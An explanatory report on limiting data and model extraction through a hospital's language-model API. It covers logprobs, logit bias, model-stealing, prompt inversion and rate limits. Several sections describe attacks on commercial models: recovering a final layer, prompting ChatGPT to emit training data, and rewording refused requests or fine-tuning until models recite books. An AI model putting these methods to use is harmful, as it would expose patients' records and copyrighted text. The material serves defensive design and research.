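A cardiologist signs in with a staff login, but a partner's program usually sends an API key. The key proves only that the sender has it. The provider links it to an organisation account, which has a contract, a bill and a list of members. The key's scopes are the operations it permits. For example, the insurer's key might allow questions about bills but not fine-tuning or access to conversation logs. RAND advises giving each application its own token with the minimum necessary privileges. If the insurer used one key for its claims system and a trial chatbot, the hospital could not revoke the chatbot's access without also cutting off the claims system.

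OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several such controls. Customers can restrict access by role, model and network address. Since September 2026, they have also been able to set expiry dates for keys and choose whether new keys may belong to people or only to service accounts. A personal key identifies who is responsible for it, but the application may stop working when that person leaves. A service account avoids this problem, but the hospital then needs to record who is responsible for it.

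Revoking a key stops further queries but cannot recover answers the caller already has. OpenAI's maximum key lifetime applies only to new keys, so an administrator who sets a 90-day limit must still find and replace older keys that never expire. Programs can avoid long-lived keys by exchanging proof of identity from their own organisation for a short-lived OpenAI token.

### Why limits depend on knowing the caller

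A per-caller limit restricts extraction only if the provider can trace each key to a real person or firm and add up everything that caller does. If each account may send 1,000 queries a day, someone who opens ten accounts unnoticed can send 10,000. OWASP recommends counting queries by user, key or session, and falling back on network address or device fingerprint if the provider has no reliable identity. The fallback is weak because everyone in a hospital may share one address, and one person can use several.

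Some providers check identity before granting access to certain models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for official business records, a government-issued ID and a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another. Under the original rule, Singh reported in *Business Standard*, one ID could verify an organisation every 90 days.

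Even a genuine ID may not identify the person using the account. In the OpenAI forum thread *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a user who had trouble with verification made their wife an administrator, and she verified the organisation with her own ID. A provider investigating the account could start with the wrong person.

Partners create a similar problem. If 300 of the insurer's employees use one program with one key, the hospital sees a single caller. The hospital can require the program to send a separate identifier for each employee, as OpenAI lets its customers do for their own users. But the insurer chooses those identifiers, so the hospital should have a contractual right to check them against the insurer's login records.

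### What an answer can reveal besides its text

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit. Software converts these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Many APIs let callers change the temperature, T, a sampling setting. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the most likely tokens. Some APIs also return logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities at T = 1, usually for only the few most likely tokens.

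Suppose the insurer asks the hospital's assistant to complete a sentence about a patient's diagnosis, and it answers "bipolar". The word alone could be a guess. If the API also gives that word a probability of 90% for this patient but only 2% for similar patients, the insurer has much stronger evidence that the model learned something about this patient. Without probabilities, the insurer would need about 400 sampled answers to estimate the 90% figure to within three percentage points.

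Sampling settings also affect what a caller can learn. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most likely continuation, which helps a caller check whether it has memorised a passage. Logit bias adds a number to the scores of chosen tokens. Developers use it to ban a word or restrict answers to "yes" and "no", but it also lets a caller investigate tokens the model would rarely choose.

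Longer answers give the caller more text per query, and more probabilities if the API returns them. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer, can include information that the answer leaves out. An assistant might discuss a psychiatric note while deciding to withhold it, and a filter that checks only the final answer would miss the disclosure. Providers protect reasoning partly because it is useful for distillation. In 2025, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* reported that even customers in OpenAI's top two usage tiers had to verify their organisation to receive reasoning summaries from o3 and o4-mini.

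### Recovering part of a model's weights

Two API features that seem harmless separately can reveal much more when a caller combines them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used returned probabilities and logit bias to recover the final layer of commercial OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

The final layer is a matrix W that turns h internal numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is only a few thousand, which restricts the possible lists of scores. If h were 2, for example, every list of 100,000 scores would lie on the same plane. Someone who collects enough lists can find h by counting the independent directions in which they vary. The same lists reveal W up to an unknown h × h transformation.

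The API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but logit bias could bring any other token into the top five. So the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores over many queries.

| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
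| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five values of h. Where the table gives an estimate, the researchers chose not to recover the layer. The attack exposed no training records, and it does not extend to earlier layers because the calculations before the final layer are nonlinear. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning this one layer, but their attack was the first to extract precise weights from a deployed commercial language model.

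The researchers warned affected providers in December 2023. On a companion web page, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they report that Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited how callers could combine logit bias and probabilities. Anthropic's API was not vulnerable because it had never offered logit bias.

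After OpenAI's change, callers could still use logit bias to steer answers, but the API began returning probabilities calculated without it. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer complained that they could no longer track the probabilities of chosen tokens.

Separating the features makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a caller can still learn the scores by observing which token the model returns under different biases. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries for each prompt. A caller with several accounts could evade that limit unless the provider pooled every user's queries, which would create a privacy risk.

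Hiding probabilities while still allowing logit bias leaves another leak. Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding errors when the bias is added can reveal the absolute size of a model's scores, which even a full list of probabilities does not contain. They reproduced the leak in vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, which organisations can use to run their own models. In their tests, subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias removed the leak. A hospital that runs one of these programs could also turn logit bias off, since its staff and partners have little use for it.

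### Recovering hidden prompts

Returned probabilities can also expose text that the operator put in the prompt. For the hospital, that could include records the system fetched to answer a question.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from next-token probabilities. It recovered 27% of test prompts to Llama 2 7B exactly. This works because the probabilities depend slightly on every word in the prompt. When the researchers replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, they could still detect the effect much later in the text.

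Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used probabilities from several successive tokens to recover prompts. Their method exactly recovered 60% of coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. One version recovered 23% of these prompts from 16 output tokens and 57% from 32.

System prompts were much harder to recover than coding prompts, with F1 scores for matching tokens of 34% to 38%, compared with 93%. A prompt containing several patient records would also be far longer than the 64-token maximum in the earlier study. These results therefore don't show that a caller could reconstruct a whole medical file, but they do show that filtering the wording of an answer is not enough if the API also returns detailed probabilities. Nazir and colleagues' method needs probabilities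 for thousands of tokens at each step, and they note that removing logit bias would block it.

### What the main providers return

Leading models now return less detail than many of their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not return logprobs or accept custom values for temperature or top_p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. The November changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra lists no change to these restrictions.

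*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has never returned logprobs and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists the maximum number of logprobs each provider documents, though individual models may return none.

| Provider | Token probabilities available to callers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 on supported models; none from GPT-6 Astra |
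| Google | Up to 20 in the API documentation; none from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic | None |
| DeepSeek | Up to 20, though some reasoning models may restrict them |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Up to 5 on supported models |

Many other services still offer logprobs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs. Even those few can reveal technical details of a model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, used the results of a single call to identify the number format the model used to compute its scores.

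### What auditors and developers lose

API callers can use probabilities to check cheaply whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and compare the average logprobs over time. In their tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on the text of answers.

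Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found much the same weakness as Carlini's team but saw it as a way to hold providers accountable. Callers can use the scores to tell whether a provider replaced the whole model or made a smaller change, such as editing a hidden prompt. They concluded that the benefits outweigh the harm and that providers need not change their APIs. That argument is weaker for the hospital, whose model may have memorised patient records.

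Other researchers have had to use weaker tests. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) could apply only a simplified version of its audit to two closed OpenAI models, and the other closed endpoints it tried returned no usable logprobs. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests estimating probabilities by sampling many answers, which is less efficient.

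For some purposes, evaluators can ask the model how confident it is. Hsiao found that on newer GPT models, a carefully designed prompt that does this gave more reliable quality ratings than logprobs on subjective tasks. Asking the model does not replace the monitoring method of Chauvin's team, which depends on very small numerical changes.

Developers also use reasoning text to tell whether an error came from the wrong document or a faulty inference. The hospital can give its engineers full reasoning and probabilities on a test system that uses invented patients and loads no component trained on real records.

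### Tiered access and borrowed credentials

Tiered access gives more detail to callers who have shown who they are and why they need it. OpenAI moves organisations up its three usage tiers as they buy more credit, but spending alone is a poor test because someone extracting data may also spend heavily. OpenAI's trusted-access programmes are closer to least privilege because they require separate approval. One provides a biology model for approved internal research, and another specialised security models for authorised testing. A provider could offer auditors output probabilities on similar terms.

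Tiered access is vulnerable to stolen credentials because the provider verifies someone once, then accepts later requests from whoever holds the credentials. A thief gets all the account's privileges. Short expiry times limit how long a stolen key works, and the provider can also require requests to come from an approved network address or carry proof that the sender holds a private certificate.

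These protections do little against a customer who resells access. The customer can forward a buyer's queries through an approved server, so the address, certificate and token are all correct. Extra privileges also make an account more valuable to resell. The hospital should therefore give detailed output to very few callers, and only for specific tasks.

### Permissions for the hospital's callers

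The table below shows one way to divide access. The answer limits are examples. A limit of 1,500 tokens is enough for a discharge letter of about 1,000 words.

| Caller | Credential | Records available | Probabilities | Adjustable settings | Answer limit, in tokens | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | Staff login | Cardiology | None | None | 1,500 | No |
| Psychiatrist | Staff login | Cardiology and psychiatry | None | None | 1,500 | No |
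| Billing clerk | Staff login | Billing | None | None | 500 | No |
| Patient-safety officer | Staff login, opened for each incident | All three departments | None | None | 1,500 | If the incident requires it |
| Insurer | One key per application, with employee identifiers | Its own customers' bills | None | None | 300 | No |
| University team | Individual logins that expire with the study | Cardiology | None | None | 500 | No |
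| Engineer | Staff login | Invented patients only | Top 20 | All | 4,000 | Yes |
| Memorisation test program | Token that expires after the test | Component under test | As the test requires | Fixed by the test plan | 50 | No |
| Outside auditor | Certificate and short-lived token | No direct access; one fixed prompt to each component | Top 20 for one token | None | 1 | No |

The outside auditor can check whether the model has changed but cannot ask about patients. The probabilities the auditor receives still depend on patient records, so each department's data steward has to approve their release.

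The university team might reasonably ask for probabilities to study how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The hospital can run that analysis itself and send the team the overall results instead of probabilities for individual patients.

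## How many queries an extraction needs

The hospital's API settings limit what a single answer can reveal, but the university team can keep sending queries. A cap on queries protects a record only if extracting that record takes more queries than the cap allows. Almost any cap would stop an extraction that needs ten billion queries, but a cap low enough to stop one that needs ten would make the API unusable.

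### Query limits before language models

Researchers first worked on this problem for statistical databases, which answer questions about groups of people while keeping individual entries secret. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models such a database as n people with one secret bit each, such as whether they have a psychiatric diagnosis. Each query is a request for the number of people in a chosen group who have the diagnosis.

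If counts are exact, an attacker can learn a patient's bit by subtracting the count for a ward without that patient from the count with the patient included. Small errors in the counts don't prevent reconstruction. As Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an attacker can treat each answer as an approximate equation and look for a set of bits that fits them all. If the attacker asks about every possible subset, which takes 2ⁿ queries, counts that are off by up to 5% of n still reveal at least 80% of the bits. If the errors are well below √n, a number of random queries roughly proportional to n is enough to recover nearly all the bits. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so counts off by only a few patients would reveal nearly every diagnosis after on the order of 10,000 queries.

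A database operator can therefore allow fewer queries or give less accurate answers. Language models need a different calculation because a single answer may contain a whole memorised passage or none of it, whereas each database count reveals a little about many people. For a model, it is more useful to estimate the chance that one query produces the passage.

### Extraction cost in bits

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) turn that chance into a security level in *Beyond Indistinguishability*. An API satisfies (l, b)-inextractability for a set of protected texts if a caller using any strategy needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any given passage of at least l tokens from those texts. The scale comes from cryptography, where b bits of security means that an attacker has to do about 2ᵇ units of work for each success, so each extra bit doubles the work.

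If p is the highest chance that a single query produces a protected passage, then

b = −log₂ p

An average is a poor basis for a cap, because some callers will be lucky. Rearranging the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the number of queries n at which a caller has a chance s of succeeding at least once:

n = ln(1/(1 − s)) / −ln(1 − 2⁻ᵇ) ≈ ln(1/(1 − s)) · 2ᵇ

For a 99% chance of success, the logarithm in front of 2ᵇ is about 4.6.

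| Chance per query | b | Average number of queries | For a 50% chance of success | For a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 693 | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 | 1 million | About 690,000 | About 4.6 million |
| 1 in 4.3 billion | 32 | 4.3 billion | About 3 billion | About 20 billion |

Suppose the best available prompt gets the hospital's assistant to output a particular psychiatric note once in 1,000 tries. Then b is about 10, and a caller needs about 4,600 queries to be 99% sure of getting the note. But to keep the caller's chance of success below 1%, the hospital would have to stop the caller after 10 queries.

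### Finding b from token ranks

The hospital could estimate p by prompting the assistant many times and counting successes. But the result would depend on the sampling settings, and settings that make one passage easier to extract may make another harder. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using ranks. They feed the model a protected text and, at each position t, sort all possible next tokens by probability. The rank rₜ is the place of the correct token in that list.

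A caller who controls the settings can make the software choose only among the k most probable tokens, and can raise the temperature until it chooses among them almost evenly. The best choice of k is the rank itself. A smaller k would exclude the correct token, and a larger one would add competitors. The chance of getting that token is then at most 1/rₜ, and the chance of getting the whole passage in one query is at most

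p ≤ (1/r₁) × (1/r₂) × … × (1/rₗ)

Suppose the correct token ranks first at 40 positions in a 50-token passage and second at the other 10. The 40 leave the bound on the caller's chance unchanged, and each of the other 10 halves it. The bound is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so b is 10. If every token ranks first, b is zero and the caller can get the passage in one query.

The method needs only one pass of the model over each text, so the hospital could check every note it trained on. The method overstates what real callers can do, because they don't know the ranks and can't choose the best k for each token. When a token isn't among the top few whose probabilities the API returns, Liu and colleagues use the model's ordinary probability instead of 1/rₜ.

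The method also assumes that the caller has all the text before the passage. This is fair for the insurer, which may have the first half of a letter and want the second. In a test on emails, prompts that Liu and colleagues optimised with hundreds of times as many queries barely did better than the real preceding text.

Fixed sampling settings can make some passages impossible to extract. When the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B with sampling restricted to the 40 most probable tokens, the extractable share of web passages levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts per passage. A passage could not be extracted if even one of its tokens ranked 41st or lower. Fixed settings don't protect a passage whose tokens all rank first.

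### Any one of many records

An employee who is curious about a neighbour wants one particular note. A thief who plans to sell diagnoses will take anyone's. For this second caller, Liu and colleagues add up the chances of all M protected passages. The chance that one query produces any of them is at most M · 2⁻ᵇ, which lowers the guarantee to

b(any) ≥ b − log₂ M

With 1,000 notes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in an answer, log₂ M is about 10 and the bound falls to about zero, so it no longer rules out a leak in every answer. If the 1,000 events are independent, a query has a 63% chance of producing at least one note, which is hardly better.

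These figures allow for the possibility that a single prompt could extract any of the notes, each with its highest probability. A real prompt is more likely to concern one patient, and an attacker who targeted patients one at a time would still need about 1,000 queries per note on average. The bound is so low because nobody has ruled out a more general prompt.

Liu and colleagues also show how many bits would restore the guarantee. To keep the chance of any leak below γ per query, b must be at least log₂ M + log₂(1/γ), where M is the number of passages. For 1,000 passages and a chance of one in a million, b must be about 30 bits, or a billion queries to extract any chosen passage. A single 500-token note contains 451 overlapping passages of 50 tokens, so with 1,000 such notes the hospital would lose nearly 19 bits. The true loss is probably smaller because overlapping passages tend to leak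 together.

### Deciding which text to protect

The passage that is easiest to extract determines b for the whole protected set. If the hospital includes its standard consent form, which the assistant can recite perfectly, b is zero no matter how hard the diagnoses are to extract. The hospital therefore has to decide which text is sensitive before measuring.

A low b doesn't prove that the assistant memorised a passage either. Liu and colleagues found that a model could produce some passages in few attempts even though they were not in its training data. This problem led Cooper and colleagues to insist on a baseline. One baseline is a general model that never saw the protected text. For many 10-token passages of web text, such a model needed about 2¹⁰ attempts, while the model under test needed one or two. A gap of that size on a psychiatric note would be a good reason to remove the note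 from the training data and retrain.

The measure also covers only exact wording, and a paraphrased diagnosis does just as much harm. Liu and colleagues argue that making a passage harder to extract also makes close variants harder to extract, if similar texts have similar probabilities. This held for most of the pairs they examined. Their argument doesn't cover a loose summary that shares few words with the note.

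### Why differential privacy does not set the number

Differential privacy limits the change in a probability, while a caller trying to extract text cares about the probability itself. If p₀ is the chance of producing a text without having seen the record, the guarantee limits the chance after training to

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Ignoring δ, suppose p₀ is one in a million, as for a six-digit patient number. With ε = 1, training can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in a million, which protects the number well. With ε = 10, the limit is about 2%. If the text is predictable enough that p₀ is one half, even ε = 1 allows a chance of up to 73%.

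Liu and colleagues conclude that protection against one kind of attack does not imply protection against the other. Their proof compares the upper limits of the two guarantees, so it establishes a gap in the guarantee but does not show that a privately trained model will leak. Their experiments suggest the gap matters. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on emails from the energy company Enron. Differential privacy reduced the share of passages they could extract, but a much smaller ε did not reduce that share by orders of magnitude, particularly for passages of 10 tokens.

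How serious this is depends on the harm the hospital wants to prevent. If the assistant would have produced the same sentence without training on the patient's record, the sentence reveals little about that patient. A publisher whose novel is quoted all over the web has more reason to complain, because the model can still recite the book.

Membership inference tests are no substitute for measuring extraction directly. Of the four that Liu and colleagues compared, the two that measure the model's confidence in a text tracked the number of queries needed to extract it fairly well, while the two that correct for how predictable the text is tracked it poorly. The test that was best at identifying training records had the weakest link to the number of queries. The correction removes predictability from the score, but predictable text is often easy to extract. Measuring extraction can't replace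 membership tests either, because a test may reveal that a patient's record was in the training data even when the psychiatric note itself is nearly impossible to extract.

The researchers found that two kinds of text could be extracted with few queries: repetitive text, such as form emails, and highly distinctive text, where the preceding words leave the model few plausible continuations. They warn that aggressively removing near-duplicates could make the remaining text more distinctive and so easier to extract. They inferred this from the pattern and did not test it, so it is a reason to measure extraction again after removing duplicates, not to keep them.

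### How far training and API limits raise the cost

Liu and colleagues also tested defences on Llama 3.1 8B, with a collection of books as the protected text. At b = 32, which allows about 4.3 billion queries per passage, they counted 20% of passages as extractable from the original model. The share fell to 0.4% for a version trained further to follow instructions and to avoid reciting its training data. When they also limited the token probabilities available through the API, it fell to 0.03%.

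These are large reductions against a caller willing to send a very large number of queries, though 0.03% of a million passages is still 300 passages. The researchers tested open models that they ran themselves, so the results provide little evidence about the filters and account checks of a commercial service.

Further training also protects less if callers can fine-tune the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that commercial models that refused to quote books at length recited them after fine-tuning. The hospital's estimate of b therefore applies only to the operations it tested, and the hospital should be cautious about letting any partner fine-tune the model.

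### Ten thousand passages for $200

The calculations so far assume that the tester has the training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call text that a model completes under those conditions "discoverable". They wanted to know how much a caller without the training data could extract.

In one study, researchers had nine open models generate a billion tokens each, then searched the public training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised text, and each model yielded between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences. The yield kept growing with more output. Generating 500 times as much text from GPT-Neo 6B produced more than 30 million sequences, about 50 times as many as the first billion tokens.

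A short test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more training text than GPT-Neo 6B, but it began to repeat itself sooner and fell behind. The mark-and-recapture method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations also cannot reliably estimate the total number of memorised passages from how often they recur. It assumes that every passage is equally likely to appear, but some appear far more often than others.

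The best-known result concerned ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, which seemed to reveal almost no training data in normal use. Nasr and colleagues found a type of prompt that made it stop responding in its chatbot style and produce training text 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200, or about two cents each, and estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as many. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and published after 90 days. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They also could not control which examples came out, so the attack was poorly suited to extracting a particular person's data.

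### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 specific books from four commercial models. They gave each model only a short opening, usually a sentence or two. If the model continued it correctly, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the text ended, or they had used a set number of queries. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

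Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request. For the other two models, the researchers sent up to 10,000 altered versions of the request until one worked. The table shows one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the continuation queries.

| Model | Attempts to get started | Continuation queries | Cost | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
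| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

The paper's detailed results give slightly lower shares for some of these runs, such as 92.3% for Claude. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the team used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but its refusals were inconsistent, and a more persistent procedure that restarted at each chapter recovered more text.

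In 34 of the 45 runs with detailed results, the researchers recovered 10% of the book or less. Extraction failed at the first step with all four models for one novel, *The Duchess War*, and for a control book published after the models were trained. The researchers extracted four books almost whole from Claude, but even with that model, the number of queries is a poor indicator of the amount of text recovered.

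| Book, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Attempts to get started | Continuation queries | Cost | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 6 | 317 | $39.85 | 97.5% |
| *1984* | 6 | 538 | $113.12 | 95.5% |
| *The Hobbit* | 23 | 1,000 | $134.87 | 70.2% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 6 | 562 | $124.49 | 5.6% |
| *Beloved* | 6 | 600 | $189.20 | 2.0% |
| *Catch-22* | 23 | 419 | $69.25 | 0.1% |

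Trying to extract *Beloved* cost more than extracting *1984* and recovered almost none of the text. If a model hasn't memorised a text, extra queries mostly produce invented text. This is somewhat reassuring for an operator, although invented output can also cause harm, for example by attributing a false psychiatric diagnosis to a patient.

In these runs, a 250-token limit on Claude's answers raised the number of queries but did not prevent the extraction.

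### Repeated attempts with feedback

*RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model recalls more when it gets corrections. A second model compares each attempt with the original passage and describes what is missing or wrong without quoting the passage. The first model then tries again, up to five times. If the first model refuses, the system rewords the request.

Across 15 copyrighted books and four large models, a single detailed prompt produced text with an average similarity to the original of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Rewording refused requests raised the average to 0.37, and adding feedback raised it to 0.46. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens from the first Harry Potter book, compared with 75 for the best earlier method. A run on the same book with DeepSeek-V3 used about 920,000 tokens and cost about $2.

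Duarte and colleagues included five books published after the models' training to check whether their feedback was telling the models what to write. They got at most one passage per book from any model. Five obscure older books also yielded far less than famous ones. Another model classified 4% of the feedback as too detailed, which is too little to explain thousands of passages.

RECAP is a tool for auditors and authors who already have the text. A caller who has never seen a psychiatric note cannot correct a model's version of it. The insurer can check parts of an answer against the file it holds, so it could supply some corrections.

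Nearly all the improvement came in the first round of feedback, and almost half of the passages didn't improve at all. Limiting callers to three or four attempts at the same passage would therefore have prevented little of this extraction.

### One record compared with a whole model

The hospital can't take its figures from these studies, because repetition and fine-tuning both affect what a model memorises. It has to measure b on its own notes, for each component and each type of access.

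The studies show that extracting a memorised text takes far fewer queries than copying a model's abilities. Copying abilities requires a great many varied answers, whereas someone who wants one memorised text needs only enough attempts to get the model started and then enough answers to cover the text's length. A whole novel took a few hundred queries. Claude's Harry Potter run recovered about 160 words per continuation query, and at that rate a 500-word discharge letter would take three or four continuation queries.

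A query budget that makes distillation impractical can therefore still allow more than enough queries to extract a patient's letter. Continuing the Harry Potter book took 480 queries, the same number that a cardiologist who asks the assistant 40 questions a day sends in 12 working days. A query limit low enough to prevent that extraction would also cut off the cardiologist before the end of the month.

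## Rate limits and quotas

The hospital can cap the number of queries a caller sends each minute, each day or over the life of the account. The per-minute and daily caps only slow extraction, because the caller can wait for them to reset.

### Four kinds of limit

A rate limit caps requests or tokens per unit of time, such as 60 requests a minute. It limits only speed, so a patient caller can still send any number of queries.

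A total quota enforces a query budget by capping the number of queries a caller may ever send under one permission. If the hospital allows the university team 2,000 answers for its study, the team can use them in a week or over a year, but the API refuses any request after the 2,000th answer. Providers also use "quota" for allowances that renew every day or month. These work like rate limits with long windows, since a caller who uses one up only has to wait.

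A concurrency cap limits how many requests a caller can have in progress at once. It mainly protects servers from overload. If a caller may run c requests at a time and each takes s seconds, the caller can complete at most c/s requests per second. With a cap of two and ten-second requests, a caller can complete up to 12 requests a minute, or more than 17,000 a day.

A spending cap limits the caller's bill, usually for a month, so the number of queries it allows depends on their price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A query with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token answer costs about 0.3 cents, not counting any hidden reasoning. A cap of $500 a month would allow about 167,000 such queries.

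In its ATLAS catalogue, MITRE recommends combining short-term limits on rate, bursts and concurrency with longer-term quotas for each user, key, customer organisation or device. This advice is in entry AML.M0004, "Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate", formerly called "Restrict Number of AI Model Queries".

### Token buckets and windows

Many services enforce rate limits with a token bucket algorithm, where a "token" is a permit to send one request, not a piece of text. Each caller has a bucket that holds up to B permits. Each request uses one, and the service adds permits at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the API refuses the request.

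The server needs to store only two numbers for each caller: the permits left, m, and the time of the last update. When a request arrives after an interval Δt, it computes

m = min(B, m + rΔt)

and accepts the request if m is at least 1. A caller can start with at most B permits and gain at most rt more during a time t, so the most requests the caller can send in that time is

B + rt

Suppose the hospital sets B to 20 and r to 20 an hour. A cardiologist can ask 20 questions in quick succession and then one every three minutes. The limit over any 24 hours is 20 + 20 × 24 = 500 questions.

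A fixed window is simpler than a sliding window. The server counts each caller's requests and resets the count at a set time. Google, for example, resets the daily request quotas of its Gemini API at midnight Pacific time. With a limit of 500 a day, a caller can send 500 requests just before midnight and 500 just after. A sliding window prevents this by counting the requests in the 24 hours before each new one, but the server then has to store or estimate each request's arrival time.

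| Method | Most requests in a few minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Shortest time for 4,600 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 500 a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | About 8 days |
| Sliding window, 500 in 24 hours | 500 | 500 | About 9 days |
| Token bucket, B = 20, r = 20 an hour | About 20 | 500 | About 9.5 days |

The choice matters a great deal for a server that must handle sudden bursts but makes little difference to an extraction that lasts more than a week.

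Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that the company's API uses a token bucket and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. A program that sends ten requests at once can therefore get errors despite being far below 60 a minute.

### Why language-model APIs also count text

Requests to a language model vary widely in size. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 input tokens in one request and can return up to 128,000. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, a caller could receive anywhere from 60 words to more than seven million tokens each minute. A caller can also put several questions into one request, which OpenAI suggests to developers who reach their request limit before their token limit.

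Providers count tokens toward rate limits differently. OpenAI sets one limit for input and output combined, and counts each request as either its estimated size or the longest answer it allows, whichever is larger. Anthropic limits input and output separately, counts only the output the model produces, and by default ignores input it can reuse from a cache. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, counts each output token as ten, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page.

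Output tokens are the most important quantity to limit when protecting data, because a model cannot leak more text than it returns. The university team's 2,000 answers, at up to 500 tokens each, contain at most a million tokens, or roughly 1,300 letters of 500 words. If the hospital trained the component on 400,000 such letters, the team could copy at most a third of 1% of them word for word, whatever prompts it used. But a list of only names and diagnoses would cover many more patients in the same number of tokens.

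The count also has to include requests from every route to the model. Anthropic lets customers submit up to 100,000 requests in a single batch, and separately limits how many can wait in the queue. If the hospital offered batches but counted each one as a single request, users could far exceed its daily limit.

### How long an extraction takes

An attacker needs 4,600 queries for a 99% chance of extracting a passage that has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each response. At 60 requests a minute, this takes 77 minutes. A quota of 500 requests a day spreads the queries over ten days, but an attacker with 20 accounts, each with that quota, can send them all in less than a day.

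The next table does the same conversion for the other probabilities, again for a 99% chance of success.

| Chance per query | Queries needed | At 60 a minute | At 500 a day | With 20 accounts at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | Under a minute | Same day | Same day |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 4,600 | 77 minutes | 10 days | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1 million | About 4.6 million | 53 days | 25 years | 15 months |
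| 1 in 4.3 billion | About 20 billion | Over 600 years | Over 100,000 years | Over 5,000 years |

A rate limit slows the caller, while a total quota blocks all queries past a set number. If the team's quota is 2,000 queries, it cannot reach 4,600 by waiting, but it would still have an 86% chance of getting the passage before the quota ran out. Both limits apply per identity, so a caller can evade them by using several accounts that the operator cannot link.

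### What providers allow

The main providers' standard limits are far higher than any in the table above. *OpenAI API Rate Limits* (Cable, 2026) lists OpenAI's monthly caps.

| Model | Tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, combined | Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input and 100,000 output | $500 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, combined | Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input and 300,000 output | $1,000 |
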